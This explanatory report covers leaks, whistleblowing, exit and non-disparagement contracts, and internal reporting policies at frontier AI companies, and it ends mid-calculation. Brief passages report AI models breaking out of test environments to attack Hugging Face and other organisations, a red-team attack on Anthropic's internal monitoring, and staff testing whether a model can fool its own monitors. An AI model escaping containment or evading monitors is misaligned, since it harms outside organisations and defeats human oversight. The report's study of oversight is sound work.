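# Leaks, whistleblowing and staff campaigns at frontier AI companies

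## What counts as an unofficial disclosure of AI research

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work there sometimes disclose research findings, safety incidents or internal decisions without the company's approval. Some tell a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist, and others publish under their own names, alone or in groups.

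A case from September 2026 has most of the usual features of an unofficial disclosure. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, described emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. According to the workers, the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, and other organisations. The workers had no permission to speak publicly, and the newspaper withheld their names. When reporters asked OpenAI about similar complaints for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian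 Express, a spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

The employees first warned people in charge at the company, and somebody later let reporters see the warning. In everyday speech, people call both of these separate acts whistleblowing, and they often call the second a leak.

### Whistleblowing, leaks and their neighbours

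The most widely used definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli. Whistleblowing, in their definition, is when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. The whistleblower must lack the authority to stop the practice, so an executive who cancels a dangerous test is not a whistleblower. Some earlier scholars counted only complaints made outside the organisation, but Near and Miceli also included internal ones, partly because nobody had yet studied whether the two work differently. Under this definition, the OpenAI employees' emails to executives already count as whistleblowing.

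"Illegitimate" is the hardest word to pin down. Near and Miceli took it from the sociologist Max Weber, and it depends on whether members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do something. An employee who proposes a better way of doing something legitimate is dissenting, not whistleblowing. But the observer judges what is legitimate, and management, perhaps with more information, may find nothing wrong with the same practice. Much of the disagreement over AI cases is about this judgement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that technology companies sometimes deny that a source is a whistleblower and see only a disgruntled employee.

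*Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* instead criticises the 1985 definition as too narrow, because consultants, auditors and customers also observe wrongdoing. The objection has some merit for AI companies, where contractors and outside advisers can work close to unreleased models. "Insider" here therefore means any current or former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of a company. In AI, whistleblowing occurs when an insider discloses perceived wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it.

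An unauthorised disclosure is any release of non-public information without the company's approval, whatever the motive and whoever receives it. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure, usually anonymous, to a journalist, an outside researcher or the public. Whistleblowing means giving a warning, which can be done through a leak or by another route. An employee who tells a reporter next month's launch date is leaking but not whistleblowing.

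In a public resignation, an insider leaves and publishes the reasons. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did this in October 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as "joining a parade of former colleagues". Former employees also speak to lawmakers. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the companies would make responsible decisions on their own. A staff open letter is a public statement by several insiders, such as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which current and former employees published in 2024. A resignation or letter is an unauthorised disclosure only if it includes non-public facts, so one that says only that the company is careless doesn't count.

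Sharing information with a third-party evaluator is the least familiar of these acts. These evaluators are outside organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that test a company's models or examine its safety practices. Companies approve much of this sharing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR staff and told its own employees to share information with them, with exceptions that included model architectures (the models' internal designs), according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

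### Four questions for sorting a disclosure

For each main type of disclosure, the table shows whether the company usually authorises it, who usually receives it, and whether the source usually gives a name and acts alone or with others.

| Type | Authorised? | Recipient | Source named? | Alone or together? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | Usually | Executives or the board | Usually, to the recipient | Either | Emails from two OpenAI employees about monitoring during tests |
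| Statement to lawmakers | Depends on the content | Legislators, often the public too | Often | Usually alone | William Saunders's Senate testimony, 2024 |
| Leak | No, or disputed | Journalist, outside researcher or public | Seldom | Either | The same OpenAI emails, once reporters saw them |
| Public resignation | Depends on the content | The public | Yes | Usually alone | David Robinson, 2026 |
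| Staff open letter | Depends on the content | The company and the public | Some or all signatories | Together | *A Right to Warn*, 2024 |
| Sharing with an evaluator | Often, within limits | An outside testing organisation | Yes, to the evaluator | Either | Anthropic staff and METR, 2026 |

The hardest question is whether a disclosure was authorised. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) studied leaks of classified information by US officials and found that much of what people call leaking happens in a grey area between full permission and none. AI companies have a similar grey area, because permission can cover a person and a topic without covering the document or the channel. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Journal that the company had authorised him to speak with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, about a proposal on model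 design. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in October 2026 and said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three deny sharing anything confidential. In a similar dispute, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said that he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

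Anonymity also comes in degrees. A newspaper's anonymous source is usually known to the reporter, who can check that the person works at the company. An anonymous signatory on an open letter may be known only to the organisers. In both cases, readers have to rely on the reporter or the organisers to check who the person is.

Accidental exposure, espionage and theft for profit fall outside these types. In an accidental exposure, nobody decides to disclose anything. For example, independent security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found bugs which let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. Espionage is covert collection for a foreign state or a rival. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports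 that Alfozan often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. The charge has not been proven, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Theft for profit means taking information to sell it or build a business on it. Near and Miceli excluded theft and embezzlement from their definition because the person who commits them intends to damage the organisation. A spy and a whistleblower could take the same document, so telling them apart depends on purpose and recipient.

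### What insiders see first

Insiders learn early how a model scored on tests of dangerous abilities and what went wrong during training. They know which models the company has built but not released, and which methods it used. They may also know which warnings managers heard before a launch and what they decided. Customers can test the finished product, but they cannot examine its earlier versions, read incident logs or see an email in which an executive refuses to delay a launch.

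Outsiders sometimes do not know that there is anything to ask about. In April 2023 OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board that a hacker had broken in. They did not tell the public, because the attack had not touched customers' or partners' data, or the FBI, because they judged that the attacker had no ties to a foreign government. *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), published by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio more than a year after the staff meeting, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. Until the incident became public, outsiders could not challenge the leaders' judgement of the risk, whether or not it was correct.

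Outsiders probably know least about the models that companies use internally, which can do damage inside the company long before any customer uses them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use in their own research to write code, generate training data and test other models. It lists what developers should report about these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Outsiders often cannot find out this information, such as how long the models run without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, or whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its own monitors.

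*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" across the industry in data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and downstream effects. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article that predates today's models, had already pointed out that the industries that design AI know more about it than the public does, and proposed whistleblower protection as one remedy.

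The public and regulators now seem to have some ways other than whistleblowing to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards, so Transformer's December 2025 argument that whistleblowing is likely the only way looks somewhat too strong. Companies publish safety reports with major launches, and several have disclosed embarrassing incidents themselves. Evaluators have also gained some access. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the company still decides how much an evaluator may see and share. After OpenAI ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

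Many of the dangers that insiders report break no law. In the emails that opened this section, the employees thought the monitoring was too weak and the schedule too fast, but nobody accused the executives of a crime. The *Right to Warn* signatories made this a central complaint. In a passage that Quartz reproduces, they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawmakers have since begun to regulate some of these risks, but a company can still break a voluntary promise, or take a risk that its own researchers consider reckless, without committing an offence. Near and Miceli's phrase "immoral or illegitimate" covers such cases, but an insider then has no statute to cite and has to argue about how much danger is acceptable.

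### Danger, promises, methods and weights

The content of a disclosure matters at least as much as its route, because different content helps different people.

Evidence of danger includes test results, incident records and ignored warnings. It shows regulators and the public that something may hurt them, often without revealing how to build anything. Balesni said he removed company secrets from his proposal before giving it to Greenblatt. However, a detailed account of a weak safeguard is both evidence of danger and useful to anyone who wants to get past the safeguard.

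Evidence of broken promises shows a difference between what a company does in private and what it has said in public. A leaked draft of a federal AI bill comes close to this. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attributes the draft to Anthropic and argues that it would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training, although the company presents itself as a supporter of regulation. This is a critic's reading of the draft, and a disappointing bill is not strictly a broken promise. Still, readers can check this kind of disclosure by comparing two documents, and nobody has to reveal a technical secret to make it.

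Technical methods are the architectures, training techniques and other know-how behind a model. Companies usually treat them as trade secrets, which are information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A rival who learns a method may be able to copy it, so a disclosure meant as a warning can speed up the development it warns about. In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". If the report was right, it concerned a technical method that competitors had reason to care about. It also gave other readers a reason to care, because it concerned monitorability, which is how well humans can notice misbehaviour by following a model's reasoning.

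Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Releasing weights gives people the working system, not just information about it such as a failed safety test, and the company cannot recover the copies once they have spread. An argument for exposing a concealed test result therefore does not justify releasing weights. No one has alleged that an insider released weights in any of the cases above.

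### Small groups, and the idea of an underground

Staff at technology companies organised publicly well before the current disputes. In 2018 more than three thousand Google employees signed a petition, written by their colleague Meredith Whittaker, against Project Maven, a US military contract for machine vision in the drone programme. Google did not renew the contract. Whittaker also helped organise that year's mass walkout over sexual misconduct and other grievances. She later said that she faced retaliation, and she left in 2019. Google's dispute with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru was also very public and ended with her exit in late 2020. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) describes her exit as a termination.

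In the more recent OpenAI case, a few researchers and an outside expert communicated somewhat secretively, using Signal chats, some of them with disappearing messages. But the people involved were largely known to one another and to the company. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. His colleague Tomek Korbak belonged to the team that OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, which had contracted Greenblatt for the same investigation. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Hindustan Times describes a handful of people who shared one concern, keeping models' reasoning visible to humans.

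Standing organisations also exist, but the known ones operate publicly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, for instance, campaigns under its own name for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. No account of these disputes describes a permanent secret network of insiders across companies, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since a competent network would avoid press coverage. The known coordination consists of petitions, letters and small groups formed for one purpose, usually by people who already worked together.

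## Exit contracts and equity that discourage speaking

Insiders who speak publicly have usually signed contracts that limit what they may say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to share confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even by citing public facts. If employees' savings also depend on the company's goodwill, it may never have to sue to enforce these agreements. In 2024 former employees gave the news site Vox hundreds of pages of OpenAI's contracts and emails, which show how this worked there.

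### From the first day to the exit papers

OpenAI employees signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined. The company's exit documents repeated this duty and defined the information it covered (OpenAI, 2024). The definition included trade secrets, data and computer programs, but also policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". The duty had no end date, and former employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of this information. This broad definition probably makes a decision to shorten a safety test as confidential as source code.

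OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the terms for the company through which staff held their equity, in units that work much like shares. The first 25% vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, so someone who left after two years had earned half. According to Vox, equity often made up most of what OpenAI employees expected to earn, and they tended to regard vested units as pay they had already earned.

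But they could not freely sell their units. OpenAI was private, and holders needed its consent to transfer units to anyone. The main chance to sell was a tender offer, an organised sale in which current and former employees sell to approved buyers. OpenAI decided when to hold one, who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price. A former employee could therefore be a millionaire on paper for years and still depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell.

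Under the 2023 agreement, anyone who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, a promise not to sue over past events. If they didn't sign, their units fell to zero. OpenAI could also remove a holder and cancel their units if it judged, in good faith, that the person's continued membership was materially adverse to its interests.

The 2023 agreement called only for a release of claims. The document that OpenAI gave departing staff also had them promise not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", again with no end date. Signatories had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could recover their equity and its legal costs. In exchange, they received only the right to keep the units they had already earned, and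 the offer lapsed after seven days.

Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign an exit contract. Threatening to take back what someone has already earned is much less common, and Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mostly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. The next month, in the LessWrong forum thread *simeon_c's Shortform*, the user simeon_c suggested that donors repay some of what this had cost him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that news outlets later valued the equity at $1.7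 million to $2 million.

He said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, but wasn't sure yet what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Other users debated whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied, so he could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI but could not use internal documents to show why.

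In Vox's first story, published on 17 May, Kelsey Piper wrote that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision for doing so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

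Vox published a second investigation on 22 May, and its documents are hard to reconcile with those apologies. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required staff to sign within 60 days to keep their units, and Altman had signed the 2023 equity agreement. When one departing employee asked for another week to read the papers, a representative insisted on the seven-day limit. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI warned him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them, which is consistent with Altman's statement that the company had never taken any back.

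OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. It did not directly say how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge. His signature proves that he approved the document, but not that he had read every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and no court ruling on his allegation is known.

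On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Los Angeles. A mutual clause also binds the company not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

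Outsiders still can't tell how many people the agreements silenced. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, counted only seven people who had publicly said that the terms did not bind them. Others may also have been free to speak but had no interest in saying so. But while the terms were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who praised OpenAI, or kept quiet about it, did so because they were content or because they were under contract.

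### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers who had filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the Commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. A contract's wording alone can break the rule, even if nobody kept quiet as a result. In 2015 the Commission sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that required staff to get permission from its lawyers before discussing certain matters, although KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed. In January 2024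 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms in client agreements.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the Commission
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
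- secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the Commission to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and require it to tell past and current staff about their rights.

The exit agreement Vox published gives mixed support to these allegations. One paragraph expressly allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the first two allegations. But the paragraph on proprietary information required the chief operating officer's consent and had no exception for agencies, so a worried reader could easily have concluded that it forbade reports to the Commission. Signatories also gave up money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. It isn't clear whether this covered the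 Commission's whistleblower awards, which the Commission pays itself. The complaint is confidential, and its exhibits may include other versions of the agreement.

Warren and Trahan (2024), both members of Congress, wrote to Altman about the clauses, and Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, told him that the agreements might be "stifling your employees". No outcome is publicly known. AIWI found no disclosure of whether the Commission had acted, but the Commission often closes investigations without an announcement, so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence either way.

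Even a full victory would have helped only some insiders. The rule protects reports to the Commission about securities violations, so an employee worried about a rushed safety test would have to connect the test to a violation such as a false statement to investors. It doesn't cover conversations with journalists or outside evaluators. A proposed federal law would ban waivers of AI whistleblowers' rights.

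### What speaking might cost, in numbers

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why control over share sales matters so much. Suppose a former employee has vested equity worth $2 million and wants to criticise the company publicly. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel her equity and, if it doesn't, a 30% chance that it will shut her out of tender offers, which would halve what the equity is worth to her because she might wait many years to sell.

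Her expected loss from cancellation is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. Her expected loss from exclusion is 90% × 30% × 50% of $2 million, or $270,000. The total is $470,000.

She also has to guess whether speaking will work. If she thinks it has a 5% chance of bringing about the change she wants, speaking is worth the expected cost of $470,000 only if she values that change at more than $9.4 million ($470,000 ÷ 0.05).

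| Situation | Chance of cancellation | Chance of exclusion from sales | Expected loss | Value of the change at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, both threats | 10% | 30% | $470,000 | $9.4 million |
| Private company that promises never to cancel | 0% | 30% | $300,000 | $6 million |
| Public company, shares she can sell freely | 1% | 0% | $20,000 | $400,000 |

In this example, a believable promise never to cancel vested equity removes only about a third of the expected loss, because the company still chooses who may sell. A stock market listing removes far more, because she can sell to anyone after a lock-up period, usually some months. The remaining 1% represents the chance that the company wins her shares back in a lawsuit.

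Even after a company lists its shares, a former employee can have financial reasons to stay quiet. If she still holds $2 million in shares and her criticism cuts the price by 5%, she loses $100,000, and selling just before she reveals bad news could be illegal insider trading. A listing helps current employees less, because they can also lose unvested shares if they are dismissed. An employee with $1 million in unvested shares and a 40% chance of dismissal for speaking faces an additional expected loss of $400,000, whether the company is private or public.

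These sums probably understate the fear, because people dread a possible loss of most of their savings more than its average value implies. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of her family's wealth, as Kokotajlo estimated for his own equity. Economists often assume that each halving of wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a 10% chance of losing the equity is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $407,000, about twice the average loss of $200,000.

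The 5% may be the most important figure. Someone who thinks her warning could reduce the risk of a catastrophe would value that change at far more than $9.4 million, but if she expects the public to ignore the warning, she has little reason to risk even a small part of her savings.

### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to want some secrecy. A signed agreement is one of the most common ways to keep trade secrets legally protected, and without one a company would find it harder to stop a rival from hiring a researcher for what she knows. Requiring permission to disclose technical details is also safer than letting each employee decide, because an employee can't always tell which details would help an attacker. But the people who give permission may be the same people whose decisions the employee wants to criticise.

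Confidentiality can also protect frank discussion. Researchers who expect to see their messages in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, which would leave a board or regulator less to find later.

In the LessWrong thread about Kokotajlo, one user said he had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements at least three times, once just to give a talk at its office. He considered such agreements normal because they left him free to discuss what he learned elsewhere, and thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse. Another user replied that people who sign non-disclosure agreements are often so unsure what they may say that they share almost nothing about the company. Both points seem right. The case for keeping particular information secret gives little support to a lifelong ban on criticism that uses public facts, or to hiding the ban itself. A mutual non-disparagement clause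 that settles a real dispute is easier to defend, because each side gives something up.

### What the companies say now

AIWI's case study compares companies' current terms using scores from the AI Safety Index, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes. The index gives up to 10 points for a public commitment that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. The scores date from early 2026, and the companies may have changed their terms since.

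| Company | Public position, according to AIWI | Score | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped non-disparagement from standard exit papers in 2024; its published policy recognises the right to report to government agencies | 7 | How many mutual agreements remain |
| Anthropic | States explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing | 10 | How many people signed its earlier agreements |
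| Google DeepMind | Some commitment, scored for Google as a whole | 7 | Whether its exit agreements restrict criticism |
| Meta | No such protection disclosed | 0 | What its agreements contain |
| xAI | No such protection disclosed | 0 | What its agreements contain |

Anthropic's severance agreements also came under public discussion in July 2024. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June. He added that people who had signed such terms were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

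A zero for Meta or xAI means that the company has published no protection, so its contracts could be harsh or harmless. Meta and Google are listed companies whose staff can sell vested shares on the stock market, so any restrictive clause there puts less of an employee's money at risk than OpenAI's did in 2024. Most of the improvements are voluntary promises by companies. AIWI, citing the legal publication Lawfare, points out that OpenAI's reversal did not change the law that had allowed it to offer those agreements, and other companies could still propose similar terms.

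## Reporting inside the company and to outside evaluators

An employee who warns a manager about a dangerous test doesn't normally break a confidentiality agreement, because the information stays inside the company. Most whistleblowers seem to start this way. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures for 2021, in which 75% of successful cases began with an internal report. Some companies now also let staff talk to outside evaluators, but the company controls both this route and internal reporting.

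### From the first report to the reply

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest public description of an internal reporting channel at a frontier AI company. Staff can go to their manager, the Compliance team, human resources, company lawyers or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of what it calls an "AI Safety Concern".

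OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, which mainly means breaking a law or a company policy, within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and takes them to a manager, who decides the outcome and any discipline. Serious allegations may also go to the board's Audit Committee. The person who made the report should hear back within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

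A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, the review can end; otherwise, Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but sets no deadline for the review.

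The weak monitoring that the two OpenAI employees emailed executives about would probably have counted as a safety concern under this policy. Compliance could have found that the executives had the authority to decide, had read the warning and had chosen to keep the schedule. It could then have closed the matter without judging whether the tests were safe.

The boundary between the two processes is also unclear. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models with dangerous abilities, as a safety concern, but intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. Whether a skipped test is assigned an investigator may therefore depend on whether someone skipped it on purpose, which is hard to know without an investigation.

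A report can also stop much earlier. OpenAI expects managers to pass on serious concerns promptly, but a manager who caused the problem has a reason not to. An anonymous report may be too vague to investigate, and the details that would make it useful may also identify the sender.

Someone who takes concerns to a company's board may still lose their role. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he hosted, he says he consulted friends in AI safety, took his concerns to OpenAI's board and was then dismissed from the testing programme for doing so. These events took place before OpenAI set up the Integrity Line in April 2024.

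### What the main companies promise

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. The table gives some of the results.

| Company | Overall | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information about reporting outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
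| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three companies have almost the same overall score for different reasons. OpenAI had published its policy but protected a narrow range of people. Anthropic protected many more people but had not published its policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied many of the details in a survey response, so part of its score is based on its own account.

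Both companies have since changed their policies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more powerful models need. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they are about the officer. AIWI called the policy partial because Anthropic has not published the documents that cover other misconduct. It praised Anthropic for promising to monitor the reporting system and have outsiders review it, a commitment no other frontier AI company had made publicly.

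OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to 13 in January 2026. In a preliminary review, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had based these recommendations on EU law and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing, with help from outside lawyers and scholars. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received them, so outside criticism may not have caused the changes.

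One of the main improvements was giving Compliance the central role. Transformer had objected that reports under the earlier policy went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the whistleblower sued. But AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance was of the lawyers and executives. It also found no right to appeal, no direct way for a dissatisfied whistleblower to reach the board's safety committee, and no figures on how many people use the system. It noted that the policy left out some duties that California law requires of the internal channel, though OpenAI may carry them out in practice.

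The protection also varies by country. In an appendix that applies only to the European Union, OpenAI extends protection to former employees, job applicants and shareholders, and promises not to reveal a reporter's identity without consent unless the law requires it.

The companies' wider safety plans don't fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' plans for preventing catastrophes against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers risk culture, audits and board oversight, was 20%. A company that combined the 12 companies' best governance practices would have scored 75%.

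Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. An internal auditor could check whether managers and Compliance had acted on past reports. Without one, the board may know only what those same people tell it. But the study scored written commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company ignores its staff.

### What insiders know about the channels

A good policy does little for employees who don't know it exists. In the 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, AIWI co-founder Karl Koch described interim results from a survey of insiders. AIWI sent separate anonymous links for each company through its own network and later invited responses publicly.

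- 55% of respondents worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a concern was serious.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. People in AIWI's network, or willing to answer a public call about whistleblowing, may distrust their employers more than most staff do. A result of 100% on any question also suggests a small or like-minded group. The first finding is less sensitive to this bias, because people who care about whistleblowing should be more likely than their colleagues to know their company's policy.

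AIWI later designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer a five-minute set of questions and an optional longer one. They don't have to name their employer. To detect impostors, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report.

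Insiders who know the channel may still have good reason to avoid it. AIWI also cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. If 75% of all whistleblowers start internally, those who do are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who go straight outside. This estimate is rough because the two percentages describe different groups of people. Part of the difference arises because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

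The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. This advice seems strongest when the people who would handle the report are responsible for the problem. But an internal report is often the fastest way to stop a dangerous test, and a regulator may take months to understand a problem that a senior engineer could fix in an afternoon.

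### Hiding reporters among false alarms

An anonymous hotline may not protect someone on a team of five, because the manager can guess who complained. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a person in authority depends on an insider's reports to catch a wrongdoer, who threatens to punish the insider if an intervention follows. If the authority intervenes only after a report, each intervention reveals that the insider talked, so the threat stops the reports.

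Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making interventions less closely tied to reports. A compliance team could sometimes inspect a project at random, and sometimes wait before acting on a complaint. The wrongdoer then can't be sure that an inspection means someone complained. They recommend starting with few interventions, until people feel safe enough to complain, and then intervening more often without making each intervention stronger evidence of a complaint.

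A staff survey can use the same idea. Suppose a company asks, "Have you seen a manager hide a safety problem?" Before anyone reads the answers, software changes a random 10% of the "no" answers to "yes" and leaves the original "yes" answers unchanged.

If 1,000 people answer and 100 of them say "yes", the other 900 say "no". The software turns 90 of those into "yes", so the company sees 190 "yes" answers, or 19%. Anyone who knows the rule can work backwards to the true rate *t*:

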